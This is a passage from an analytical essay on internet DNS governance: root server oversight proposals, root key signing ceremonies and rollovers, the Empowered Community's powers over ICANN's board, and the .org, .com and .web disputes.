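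The episode shows only that the approval procedure works for an uncontroversial proposal. The five regional registries vote through the Number Resource Organization (NRO). The NRO's *ASO Decision on ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 and 18* (2026) explains that the organisation asked its communities for comments, received no substantive concerns and decided to support the amendments, which did not affect its own work. The changes are defensible, because a review is of little use if the next one starts before anybody can tell whether its advice worked, and the power to call a special review is untouched. But the amendments make scheduled scrutiny less frequent. They also move some details of how the committee operates out of the bylaws and into its charter, which is easier to change. Lori Schulman, a participant in the forum, welcomed this as a way to keep the bylaws simple,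 but it also means that fewer of the committee's working rules now require the Empowered Community's approval.

### Who supervises the root servers?

None of these checks applies to the twelve root server operators. Signatures limit the harm an operator can do, but an operator could still serve an old copy of the root zone or stop answering. In ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026), the transcript of a public session in March, Brad Verd described the operators as governing themselves, with no outside body above them.

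The transition made some operators uneasy about this. In 2015, their advisory committee at ICANN began asking who was holding them accountable, and for what. It proposed a model in 2018, and a working group chaired by Verd later developed a final version. The group included all twelve operators, along with registries, ICANN's security committee and the IETF. In *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*, Verd (2026) told ICANN's board that the group had approved its report by consensus on 18 February, after 59 teleconferences since 2022.

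The plan would create a council with 24 votes. Each operator would have one vote, generic registries would share six, and country-code registries would share six. IANA, the IETF and Verisign, as Root Zone Maintainer, would send liaisons who could speak but not vote. GWG's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) lists the council's planned functions, including monitoring performance, handling reports of security incidents, managing money, and designating or removing operators. The council would write its procedures during the first two phases, when it would have no authority over anyone, and could make binding decisions only in the third.

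ICANN's security committee praised the operators for an "exemplary uptime record" and supported the model as a foundation, but wanted more detail on several important points (SSAC 2025). The Internet Architecture Board was more worried, and complained during the public consultation that the draft did not explain in enough detail how the operators would become accountable and transparent (IAB 2025). In October 2026, with the final plan before ICANN's board, the IAB objected much more strongly.

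Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*, a report in a German domain-industry newsletter, summarises the Internet Architecture Board's letter of 15 October on the planned model for overseeing the root servers. The Board argues that the model could not hold operators to account, yet would offer them secure funding and, in effect, a guaranteed future. It wants six changes before anyone sets up a council. Internet users, governments, address registries and the standards bodies should also have votes, and the operators, the registries and the remaining groups should carry equal weight. No organisation should get two votes for having two roles. Verisign otherwise might, since it runs both root servers and .com. An independent panel should hear appeals over the appointment, suspension and removal of operators. The council itself should answer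 to the community as ICANN's board does, and its funding should be settled in advance.

The arithmetic supports the complaint about votes. If the council decided by simple majority, it would need 13 votes to remove an operator, and the registries have only 12. At least one operator would have to vote against a colleague, knowing that its own performance might be reviewed next. But the operators have run the service for decades without a supervisor, and ICANN cannot order them to accept one. When asked at the March session what would happen if an operator refused to join, Verd replied that the report did not specifically deal with this. Bringing in all twelve operators may require giving them half of the votes. That would justify a generous share for them at the start, but hardly the lack of independent appeals, which would also protect an operator from unfair removal.

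Michael Palage, a lawyer who has worked in ICANN's processes for more than 25 years, objected to the plan because he thought the council might become too powerful. Three of the 13 root server identities belong to parts of the US government: NASA, the Defense Department and the US Army's research laboratory. In *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, an opinion piece published on CircleID in early March 2026, he warned that a committee under a Californian corporation could revoke the government's right to run what it regards as critical national infrastructure. He feared the Trump administration might respond with an executive order to take back the IANA functions.

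Palage is right that the plan includes a power to remove operators, but he overstated how soon it might be used. He suggested that a collision could come within a week, at ICANN's meeting in Mumbai. Verd told that meeting that the board would not act on the report during the meeting or immediately afterwards, and that the report set out no process for removing an operator. The US agencies would also have three votes on the council. It is unclear what a removal would achieve. Karl Auerbach, the former ICANN director, commented under the article that he knew of no legal relationship between ICANN and the operators, and that the only leverage he could see was restricting who receives the root zone file. But the file is public, and resolver software around the world already contains the servers' addresses, so a US agency that ignored its removal could keep answering queries with correctly signed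 data for years.

ICANN's board had not decided whether to approve the plan by late October 2026. CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reported on 13 October that staff would present timelines and possible safeguards at a workshop in Bali that month, with no sign that the board would approve the plan there. ICANN published the Internet Architecture Board's letter on 21 October, and Domain Brief reported that the directors were still deliberating.

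## Who holds the root key?

Running a root server does not give an operator access to the two keys that sign the root zone, so most operators could not alter the file without failing the signature check. Two operators have a key through their other roles. ICANN's affiliate PTI holds the Key Signing Key (KSK), and Verisign holds the zone-signing key as Root Zone Maintainer.

### What each key can do

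The KSK signs only the root's list of keys, and the zone-signing key signs every other record. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that most signed domains have a similar pair of keys, but one organisation usually holds both. Splitting the keys also lets PTI keep the KSK offline in a vault, since it needs that key for only a few signatures, while Verisign signs each day's versions of the file with a zone-signing key that it replaces every quarter.

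Verisign could redirect everyone who visits a .se website to its own servers by changing the entry for .se and signing the result with the zone-signing key. Resolvers would accept the change. Verisign would be breaking its contract, and the published file would expose the change, but no vault or outside witness would prevent Verisign from signing it.

PTI limits this risk by renewing Verisign's authority for only three months at a time. For each quarter, it signs nine versions of the key list in advance. Each signature is valid for 21 days, and a new one starts every ten days. If PTI stopped signing, resolvers would stop accepting Verisign's key once the last signature expired. That could take months, because PTI cannot withdraw a signature it has already handed over without replacing the KSK. The signatures it made in August 2026 last until the end of the year.

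PTI could do more with the KSK. It could sign a key list that contained a zone-signing key of its own, then use that key to sign a false root zone without needing Verisign's key. The root servers take their copies from Verisign, so PTI would have to get the false zone to resolvers by another route, perhaps through the root servers that ICANN runs. PTI could also certify a zone-signing key for another company if Verisign stopped work. Verisign could not replace PTI, because resolvers would reject a key list that lacked the KSK's signature.

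Both abuses are hypothetical. To make collusion harder, ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control access to one key from helping control access to the other.

### Inside a key ceremony

PTI uses the KSK at key ceremonies, which it usually holds four times a year. It has two sites, labelled East and West in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The 62nd ceremony, on 12 August 2026, was mainly to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year. It was held in El Segundo, California, according to Branscombe's *Key change* (2026).

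Each site stores the KSK in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that sign with the key internally and detect attempts to open them. The key leaves a module only as an encrypted backup. Neither the modules nor the computer that operates them is connected to a network.

Before a ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a file of the public keys it wants signed. PTI staff carry this file to the offline computer on removable media. The ceremony administrator, who leads the meeting from a prepared script, can enter the safe room only with another staff member, the internal witness. Two other staff members, called safe security controllers, then open the safes that contain the modules and a set of safe deposit boxes.

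The boxes belong to the Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet community who have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each officer keeps the physical key to one box, which holds the officer's smartcard in a numbered tamper-evident bag. The officer therefore has no card at home, and PTI, which stores it, is not supposed to open the box alone. Three of the seven officers must be present before anyone opens a box. They insert their cards into a module one at a time and enter a PIN, and after the third card the KSK is ready to use.

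PTI and Verisign next compare a short fingerprint of the file by telephone or another separate channel, to check that nobody swapped the file on the way. The computer also tests whether Verisign has the private halves of the keys it submitted. The module then signs the key lists, and PTI returns them to Verisign, which checks the signatures against the published trust anchor. Finally, the officers use their cards to deactivate the KSK, or staff shut the module down.

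Cameras record the whole procedure. Staff review the logs after each ceremony and archive them for at least ten years. An accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign audits the operation once a year. IANA reported that the audit for the year to 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions. These audits are good evidence that PTI follows its own procedures, but they are not meant to test whether those procedures give the right people control.

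The officers attend partly as observers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks them to give feedback during the ceremony and then attest to the wider community how it went. They do not decide what the root zone contains. The file at the ceremony holds Verisign's keys and no entries for domains such as .se or .com, and Verisign will use those keys to sign changes that nobody has requested yet. An officer who disagreed with ICANN's approval of a new top-level domain could not veto it. He could only withhold his card from the signing of all the keys, and if enough other officers did the same, every signed name on the internet would be at risk.

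### How many people it takes

The rule for the officers is a *k*-of-*n* threshold, in which at least *k* of *n* people have to take part. Misuse requires *k* people who are willing to cheat. A refusal succeeds once fewer than *k* people are left who are willing to act, so the number needed to block is

*n* − *k* + 1.

When three of seven officers are needed to use the key, misuse takes three officers and blocking takes 7 − 3 + 1 = 5. With *n* officers, the two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that misuse takes one more officer and blocking takes one fewer.

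PTI uses a different threshold for its backups. Seven other volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keep cards in tamper-evident bags in places they choose around the world. Any five of them can reconstruct the key that decrypts the backups of the KSK, so any three can prevent recovery by refusing to take part. The different thresholds make sense because signing has to happen every quarter, even if a few volunteers can't attend, while recovery should almost never happen and so can be made difficult.

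The threshold counts only the officers, though. Signing also requires staff, as the table shows.

| Barrier | Needed to pass it | Enough to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness | Everyone available for either role |
| Safes | One of two people in each of two safe controller posts | Both people in the same post |
| Activation of the KSK | Three of seven Crypto Officers | Five Crypto Officers |

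Misusing the key means getting past every barrier, which takes at least seven people in four different roles, but blocking any one barrier is enough to stop a ceremony. The two staff members who share a safe controller post could do this together, at least until ICANN appointed someone else. ICANN's managers could also decline to hold a ceremony. The figure of five for outsiders therefore overstates how hard it is for insiders to stop the signing.

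It also overstates the officers' power to stop it. IANA's list shows PTI replacing officers for East and West separately, which implies that each site has its own seven. Both sites hold everything PTI needs to sign. If five western officers stayed away, PTI could hold the ceremony at the eastern site, so a full boycott would take ten of the 14 officers. PTI could also try to replace the absent officers, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* covers what to do when an officer's key is unavailable. The officers can expose an abuse much more easily than they can prevent the KSK from operating.

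ICANN says it chose the combinations of people so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people to get through would be less than one in a million. A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. For each safe controller post, the chance that at least one of its two holders is dishonest is 9.75%. If there is one administrator and one witness, each has a 5% chance of being dishonest. Multiplied together, these give

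0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 0.00000009,

or about one in 11 million.

The multiplication is valid only if each person turns dishonest independently. But the four staff members work for the same organisation, and its leadership could instruct them all. If they all obeyed, only the officers would remain, and the probability would rise to about one in 270. Staff could also tamper with a file and deceive honest officers into activating the KSK for it. Comparing fingerprints with Verisign reduces that danger, provided the officers can see that the comparison has happened.

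Another weakness is that a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the practice statement, including its thresholds. The committee normally gives public notice of important amendments, but it decides which ones are important, and it can make urgent security changes effective as soon as it publishes them. In 2026 ICANN needed the Empowered Community's consent to let the Customer Standing Committee have alternates, but the practice statement gives the three-of-seven rule no comparable protection.

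### If the key were lost or stolen

PTI would discover the permanent loss of the KSK at the next ceremony at the latest. It must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the start of the quarter it covers, so Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. PTI aims to publish a new key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it, which would fit within the 33 days with about a day to spare.

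Normally the current KSK signs a key list that includes its successor, and a resolver that sees the successor there for 30 days automatically adds it to its trust anchors. A lost KSK cannot sign anything new, so operators would have to install the replacement some other way. ICANN warns that a resolver without the replacement would become inoperable. Thirty days is very little time to reach everyone who runs a resolver, when the planned change of 2026 allowed 21 months.

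The waiting period also gives some protection against theft. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that someone who tried to introduce a bogus key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for more than a month before resolvers trusted the key. But a thief who had the current KSK could use it at once to sign false data. PTI's main defence against that is to stop anyone from extracting the key.

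### The first change of key, and the pandemic

PTI planned to replace the original KSK, in use since 2010, in October 2017. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust by sending a special query to the root servers, and in the months before the change these reports were confusing. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers reported root keys that had never existed. Others appeared to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, possibly because several resolvers were sharing an address. (Wessels works for Verisign and Arends for ICANN.)

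ICANN could not tell how many resolvers would fail, so it postponed the change for a year. During that time, engineers contacted developers whose software lacked the new key and operators who did not seem to be using it. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Wessels and Arends, who are assessing their own employers' project, write that the mechanism worked and that better preparation by the affected organisations could have prevented the few disruptions. Hackaday writes that the change did not go "entirely smoothly", but gives no details that contradict their account.

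Postponing the key change was sensible, and it showed how little the holder of a root key can do without the people who rely on that key. PTI had the new key ready but could not inspect most of the machines that needed to trust it, let alone update them.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. According to Wessels and Arends, remote attendance replaced in-person meetings in 2021, and normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. Officers watching from home could not open boxes in California, so somebody on site must have opened them. The officers could still watch and object, but part of the physical barrier between staff and the KSK was gone.

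Under the current practice statement, PTI may depart from its normal controls after a disaster as far as it needs to keep signing, if its management consents and it documents the changes. With the approval of executives on both sides, PTI and Verisign may also have signatures made further ahead than usual, which PTI then keeps in secure storage. These signatures let PTI call on the officers less often. PTI probably needs this flexibility, since without it there might be no root zone that resolvers accept. But it weakens the requirement for the officers' consent most in a crisis, when outsiders would have most reason to want it.

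### The change of October 2026

The next change also ran late. PTI had intended to replace the KSK every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. PTI generated a new key in 2023 but retired it unused because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the security modules. It bought modules from another maker, generated the present key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024, and copied it to its second site that July. The practice statement provides for a change after five years of operation, or as required, but the first two root keys each stayed in service for about eight years.

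Resolvers that update automatically could begin to trust KSK-2024 in February 2025, 30 days after it appeared in the root zone. Others depend on an administrator or a software vendor's update, as an earlier CircleID post, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explains. By July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys had the new one, according to ICANN. This was encouraging, but the figure does not measure how many users were covered. A resolver in the remaining 5% might serve one household or millions of customers, and many resolvers do not report at all. In August ICANN (2026) published guidance in seven languages and urged operators who had configured their trust anchors by hand to check them.

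PTI made the signatures for the change at the ceremony of 12 August. These signatures covered the whole last quarter of the year, so the officers did not have to meet again on the day of the change. On 11 October, Verisign began publishing the key list with KSK-2024's signature instead of the old key's.

Some resolvers could keep the old list for up to two days, so the first reports could not show whether the change had worked. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an account of the first days in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reported no major disruption. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers validated the root's data, though Google's was still using a stored copy with the old signature. By Tuesday morning, two days after the change, nobody had reported a problem on a mailing list where DNS operators discuss faults.

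A few systems did fail. An administrator wrote in a forum for the Zimbra mail software that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer find signed domains and emails were stuck. An owner of an ASUS router reported that its built-in software knew only the old key, so lookups failed whenever signature checking was on. Neither report shows how many machines had the same fault. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone to plan. This is stronger evidence than the quiet first two days because the stored lists should have expired by then, but ICANN was responsible for the change and its announcement gives no count of the failures.

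The old key, KSK-2017, no longer signs the root zone, but PTI has not yet destroyed it and can switch back to it until the key is revoked. PTI is due to revoke it on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS, and resolvers that update automatically will then stop trusting it. IANA expects to remove the key from the root zone on 22 March. PTI plans to delete the private half at a ceremony on 29 April and to generate the next KSK the following day. The new key is to use the ECDSA signature method instead of RSA. ICANN's consultation on the switch received 12 submissions, including some technical objections, according to its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to carry out its proposal unchanged and to retire the last RSA key in 2029.

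## How can the community overrule ICANN's board?

The Empowered Community is responsible for restraining ICANN's board, since PTI and Verisign both work for ICANN and are poorly placed to do so. It can veto some of the board's decisions and dismiss directors. People and organisations that ICANN has harmed can also ask the board to reconsider a decision, or take ICANN to arbitration.

### Why ICANN has no members

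The Empowered Community is a non-profit association under California law, legally separate from ICANN. Its five groups, called Decisional Participants, represent internet addresses, country-code domains, generic domains, individual users (through the At-Large Advisory Committee, or ALAC) and governments (through the Governmental Advisory Committee, or GAC). The association has no staff and may not own property. Five representatives forward its notices and count its votes, but each must follow their group's instructions.

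The association's legal power comes from being ICANN's sole *designator*, the term in California law for someone with the right to choose a non-profit corporation's directors. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the association appoints 15 of the 16 voting directors, and ICANN's president holds the other seat automatically. These appointments are a formality, because the association must accept the nominating bodies' choices. A nominating committee chooses eight directors, the three organisations for addresses and domains choose two each, and the users choose one.

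The association can decide whether to remove a director. Before joining the board, each director signs a resignation letter that takes effect automatically if the community removes them. But directors owe their duties to ICANN, not to the groups that chose them, so a group cannot tell its director how to vote.

The community would have had a stronger position as a member of ICANN. The drafters considered making it the sole member but rejected the idea, according to BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members*. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains that they did not want to turn ICANN into a mass-membership corporation, expose participants to uncertain legal duties or pretend that a register could list all the world's internet users. Only the concern about legal duties is an argument against a sole member, because the register would then have contained just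 one name.

The drafters' choice of a designator left the community without a general right to direct the corporation. A designator can choose and remove directors, but its other powers are only those the bylaws grant. The Empowered Community cannot propose a change to the bylaws, write policy or order PTI to restore an entry in the root zone. The drafters partly made up for this by adding specific rights, such as the right of any three participants together to demand an independent investigation of a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement.

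### What the community can do

The Empowered Community has the power to:

- remove a single director, or all of them except the president;
- reject the annual budget of ICANN or IANA, or ICANN's operating and strategic plans;
- reject an amendment to a *standard* bylaw;
- approve or refuse an amendment to a *fundamental* bylaw or to the articles of incorporation, or a sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets;
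- reject certain changes to how PTI is governed, and make the board look again if it turns down recommendations on PTI's work or replacement;
- start a reconsideration request, mediation or an Independent Review Process (IRP), and sue ICANN to enforce its own rights.

An amendment to a standard bylaw takes effect unless the participants reject it, while an amendment to a fundamental bylaw takes effect only if they approve it. The fundamental bylaws include the rules for the Empowered Community itself, so the board cannot abolish the community's powers on its own.

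### From a petition to a vote

An individual who wants the community to reject a budget, a plan or a standard amendment has to go through one of the five groups:

1. ICANN's secretary notifies the participants of the board's decision. For the next 21 days, anyone may petition a participant to oppose it, under that participant's own rules. An objection to a budget or plan generally has to concern an issue that somebody raised during the public consultation.
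2. The participant accepts or refuses the petition. If it accepts, it needs the support of at least one other participant within seven days of the end of the petition period.
3. ICANN holds a community forum, at which the public can discuss the matter with directors and staff. The forum does not decide anything.
4. Each participant has 21 days to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as an abstention.

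The periods for petitions, support and voting take 49 days if they all run their full length, and the forum adds to that. This is much slower than a change to the root zone, which takes effect within hours, but it leaves little time for groups that have to consult volunteers around the world. The chair of the governments' committee called the timetable a challenge at the Empowered Community's first forum, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017).

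Annex D of the bylaws sets the thresholds, and BTW Media summarises them. Approvals need no petition because they begin with a board proposal.

| Decision | Participants needed to get past the petition stage | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 2 | At least 4 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Reject a standard bylaw amendment | 2 | At least 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Approve a fundamental bylaw amendment | No petition | At least 3 in favour, at most 1 against |
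| Approve a sale of substantially all assets | No petition | At least 4 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Recall the whole board | 3 | At least 4 in favour, at most 1 against |
| Start an IRP in the community's name | 2 | At least 3 in favour, at most 1 against |

The limit on objections matters only for decisions that need three votes, because when four are needed, only one participant is left to object. Such a decision passes with three in favour, one against and one abstention, but fails with three in favour and two against. Abstentions always count against change. If two participants abstain, the other three cannot reject a budget, and if three abstain, a fundamental amendment fails even if the board wants it.

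Removing a single director follows different rules, which depend on who chose the director. If one of the five groups did, that group alone decides, by a three-quarters majority. It must first invite the director and the chair of the board to talk, and if the vote fails, it generally cannot try again during the same term. If the nominating committee chose the director, all the participants vote.

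High thresholds make it hard for one well-organised interest to take over ICANN. NTIA (2016) reported that the governance experts the US government consulted before the handover thought a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote". But the thresholds also protect the board. It can adopt a budget by its ordinary vote, while its opponents have to win the support of four groups with different interests before a deadline.

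### When governments gave the advice

The governments' committee advises the board and also votes in the Empowered Community. A special rule stops it from persuading the board to do something and then voting to defend the result. Suppose the governments agree to advise ICANN to pay for a new programme, and the board includes it in the budget on that advice. If another participant petitions to reject the budget, the governments may give their views but cannot vote. The usual threshold of four votes for rejection would then require all four remaining participants to agree, so it falls to three, with at most one against.

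This rule, known as the *GAC carve-out*, covers only advice that the committee adopted by full consensus, and it applies only if the board declares that the advice was a material factor in its decision. If the board denied that the advice influenced it, the governments would keep their vote. When the community decides whether to recall the whole board, the governments lose their vote only if an IRP panel has already found that the board broke the articles or bylaws when it followed their advice.

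### Asking the board to reconsider

A person or organisation that cannot win the support of a Decisional Participant may still be able to challenge ICANN alone. Anyone materially affected by something the board or staff did or failed to do can file a request for reconsideration, normally within 30 days. The request must argue that ICANN contradicted its mission, commitments, values or policies, or that it overlooked important information or relied on false information.

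An ombudsman normally evaluates a request for reconsideration within 15 days. A board committee then makes a recommendation, and the full board decides within 135 days of the committee receiving the request. ICANN bears the normal administrative costs. Anyone who needs a faster decision must ask for urgent treatment within two business days after the board publishes the resolution being challenged. The Empowered Community can also file a request if its participants agree.

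The board does not have to follow its committee's recommendation on a reconsideration request, so the directors who made a decision also judge the complaint against it. This makes reconsideration useful for correcting a mistake but much less useful against a decision the board made deliberately.

### Taking ICANN to arbitration

In the IRP, outsiders decide the dispute. A claimant must show that the alleged violation directly caused it an injury, but the Empowered Community doesn't have to, because it counts as affected by everything the board and staff do. The bylaws strongly encourage the two sides to negotiate before the claimant files.

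Three arbitrators hear the case. The claimant and ICANN each choose one, and those two choose the third. They should come from a standing panel of at least seven experts, independent of ICANN, who serve five-year terms. If no such panel exists, the arbitrators are chosen from elsewhere in the same way. They should decide within six months, though the IRP's rules can allow longer.

The panelists examine the facts afresh, without presuming that ICANN was right, and decide whether it broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. They may not replace the board's judgement with their own merely because they would have decided differently. If the dispute concerns the directors' duties to the corporation, the board's decision stands as long as it falls within the range of reasonable business judgement. Anyone who claims that ICANN failed to enforce its contract with PTI must show a material breach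 that caused material harm.

The arbitrators declare whether ICANN broke its rules, but they do not replace its decision with their own. They can also recommend that ICANN suspend the disputed action during the case. To get this interim relief, a claimant must show that the harm could not be repaired later, that the case is strong or raises serious questions, and that the balance of hardship clearly favours the claimant.

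ICANN has agreed to treat the ruling as final and binding, as far as the law allows. Either side may have a right to appeal to the full standing panel within 60 days. The board must state publicly whether it will comply, and if the Empowered Community brought the case and won, ICANN has 30 days to comply. If the board refuses, the winner can ask a court to enforce the ruling. ICANN's bylaws are meant to let the court do this without re-examining the arbitrators' findings of fact or law. However, a court can enforce the ruling only as far as it is clear what ICANN must do. If the ruling orders ICANN to decide again, ICANN may reach the same decision with better reasons.

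The Empowered Community is in a better position than other claimants. ICANN pays all of the Community's legal costs in an Independent Review Process, while others pay their own lawyers. If ICANN refused to accept the removal of a director, the Community could usually go straight to court, where ICANN has given up the right to argue that the Community lacks legal personality.

Neither reconsideration nor the IRP covers disputes over who should run a country's domain. If ICANN transferred .se to someone else, for example, the current manager could not use either procedure to challenge the transfer. Shull and colleagues had wanted an independent panel for such disputes. The manager could, however, try mediation and then an IRP if PTI repeatedly mishandled its requests. The IRP also excludes claims about internet addresses and protocol parameters, whose communities have their own agreements with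 ICANN.

### The petition of June 2026

On 3 May 2026, ICANN's board approved the fundamental amendments on the oversight of PTI and a standard amendment that would let ICANN suspend several reviews of its own conduct. The standard amendment would take effect unless the participants rejected it.

The amendment concerned the Specific Reviews, in which community volunteers examine ICANN's accountability and transparency, its security, the directory of domain name registrants, and the effects of new top-level domains on competition and consumers. The pause did not affect the separate reviews of PTI's work. The last accountability review team reported in May 2020. The next review was overdue under the bylaws, and the board had been postponing it by resolution.

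The amendment allowed a 12-month pause, extendable to 24, while a group from across the community worked out a better system. The obligation would then return if nobody had agreed on a replacement. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: overlapping reviews had helped to cause the existing problems, and the pause would bring ICANN back into compliance with its bylaws while the group finished its work. Most of the 13 commenters supported it, including the registries, the registrars and the root server operators' advisory committee. Some supporters also asked for regular progress reports. A group representing non-commercial users agreed to the pause only as a limited exception, and did not want it to become a general way of suspending ICANN's obligations.

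ALAC filed its petition on 1 June. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the committee objected that the board was changing its obligations only after failing to meet them for years. It also complained that nothing guaranteed a new system, that ICANN had not properly carried out recommendations from earlier reviews, and that the board cared more about income from new top-level domains. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (2026), Jonathan Zuck, ALAC's chair, invited the other participants to support the petition. He worried about the precedent and suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws".

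ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not deliver its recommendations until September 2029, more than nine years after the last. That date assumes the longest possible pause, followed by 90 days before the review starts and a year to complete it. With a 12-month pause, the recommendations could arrive in 2028, still about eight years after the last ones.

ALAC's strongest objection is to changing a rule after breaking it. A deadline does little to constrain a board that can change it after missing it. The charge about income is weaker, because the petition offers no evidence that money influenced the decision. ALAC also understated how much notice ICANN had taken of its earlier comments. According to ICANN's summary, staff planned to remove a ground for extending the pause that ALAC had questioned, and to require written reasons for any extension. No commenter, including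 ALAC, had called the 24-month limit too long.

Other groups had until the end of 8 June, California time, to support the petition. ALAC filed it on the last day of the petition period, which left them only a week. The deadline for support does not depend on when a petition is filed, so an earlier filing would have given them longer to consult.

The five regional address registries asked their communities whether to support the petition. NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) reports that they received no input in favour and therefore declined to support it. The country-code council held a special meeting, considered comments from domain managers and also declined. Neither the governments' committee nor the generic-domain organisation offered support. The generic-domain organisation's position was unsurprising because its members include the registries, registrars and non-commercial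 users, who had accepted the pause. The petition lapsed on 9 June because ALAC had found no second supporter, as Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records.

The lapse shows that the other groups did not want to reject the amendment, but not that they were all satisfied with it. If the petition had gained one more supporter, ICANN would have had to hold a forum on the pause, where the undecided groups could have heard both sides before voting. BTW Media proposes a hearing without a vote, or more time to gather support, before a petition can fail for lack of support. This would be a modest improvement, since a hearing cannot overturn a decision. It would also take more of the volunteers' time, and their shortage of time was one reason for the pause.

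An earlier petition had failed at the same stage. On 19 June 2025, ALAC asked the Empowered Community to request reconsideration of the board's decision to keep postponing the accountability review. The community's other members had 21 days to support the petition, and none did. The country-code council said it shared ALAC's concern about the delays but wanted a pause to rethink the reviews before another one began. ICANN's board later proposed much the same kind of pause.

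BTW Media calls the 2025 petition the first practical test of the system, and no earlier petition is known to have got further. There may have been others that attracted less notice. According to ICANN's transcript of the forum in Seville on 11 June 2026, two days after the second petition lapsed, Avri Doria said she had taken part in "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community, but she did not name them. As far as the public record shows, the five participants have never held a final vote on whether to overrule the board.

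## Have the accountability mechanisms worked?

Because there has been no vote, the best evidence about ICANN's accountability comes from disputes that people fought by other means. Most concern who may run a top-level domain and how much the operator may charge.

### The sale of .org

The Internet Society, a non-profit, has managed .org since 2002 through its subsidiary, the Public Interest Registry (PIR). In 2019 ICANN renewed PIR's contract and removed the cap on .org prices, although more than 3,000 commenters objected. The Internet Society then proposed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm.

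*The IANA Transition at Five* (Rosenzweig, 2021) explains why the sale caused alarm. The Ethos group included a former chief executive of ICANN. It planned to borrow $360 million for the purchase and, as a business, would also owe tax. Critics expected it to recover these costs by raising prices or cutting service. The objectors included a group of more than 800 non-profits, an association of state charity officials, several members of Congress and ALAC.

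None of the Empowered Community's five participants filed a petition. In 2020 California's attorney general, who has some authority over non-profit corporations based in the state, wrote to ICANN questioning whether the sale would comply with California law. The board rejected the sale 15 days later.

Rosenzweig concludes that the protests alone would probably not have stopped it. He has his own interests. His consulting firm has had clients with a stake in the DNS, he once did work for Verisign through a third party, and before the handover he urged the Senate to insist on a trial period.

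Drazek, Carter and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a retrospective published in 2022. All seven authors had helped prepare the transition. They include Keith Drazek of Verisign, Milton Mueller, and two employees of auDA, which runs Australia's .au domain. They argue that the board knew the Empowered Community could challenge an approval through reconsideration or an IRP, and that this prospect "cast a long shadow" over its deliberations. But they offer no evidence from the deliberations, and they mention that ICANN's legal staff had recommended the transfer.

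The order of events supports Rosenzweig's view. The community's powers had existed since 2016, and the protests were well under way before the attorney general wrote, yet the board refused only after his letter. The protests helped to bring him in, but people could also protest before the transition, and ICANN's rules cannot guarantee that a state official will take an interest next time.

### The price of .com

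In 2012 the Commerce Department made Verisign freeze the price it charges registrars for .com names. In January 2020 ICANN invited comments on a contract amendment that would let Verisign raise that price by 7% a year in four of the next six years, for a total increase of about 31%.

Rosenzweig reports that ICANN received more than 9,000 comments and that over 98% of them opposed the increase, but acknowledges that some came from domain name traders who stood to lose profit. The commenters were also self-selected, so the percentage doesn't show what owners of .com names in general thought. But the commenters had good reason to complain that ICANN had published no economic case for the increase.

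ICANN's chief executive received the staff's summary of the comments on 26 March and announced the next day that he would sign. ICANN said that regulating Verisign's prices was up to the US government. The process took less than three months, and the comments did not stop the price increase.

Rosenzweig faults the Empowered Community for not even considering the matter officially. This is partly unfair, because the community cannot reject a contract between ICANN and a registry. It could have asked for reconsideration or started an IRP, but it would have had to show that ICANN had broken its own rules. A price increase can be unpopular, and even unjustified, without breaking them. The drafters gave the community a say over budgets, plans and bylaws, but many decisions that cost domain owners money are made in contracts.

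### Ten years over .web

Seven companies applied to run .web, which Rosenzweig describes as perhaps the only viable competitor to Verisign's .com and .net. ICANN auctioned it in July 2016, and Nu Dotco won with a bid of $135 million. Days later, Verisign disclosed that it had supplied the money. In return, Nu Dotco had promised to transfer the .web contract to Verisign if ICANN consented. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this arrangement broke the rules for applicants and argued that ICANN should disqualify Nu Dotco.

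The US Justice Department investigated the deal and closed its inquiry in January 2018 without taking action. That June, ICANN's staff moved towards signing a contract with Nu Dotco, although nobody at ICANN had decided whether the arrangement was allowed. Afilias started an IRP in November.

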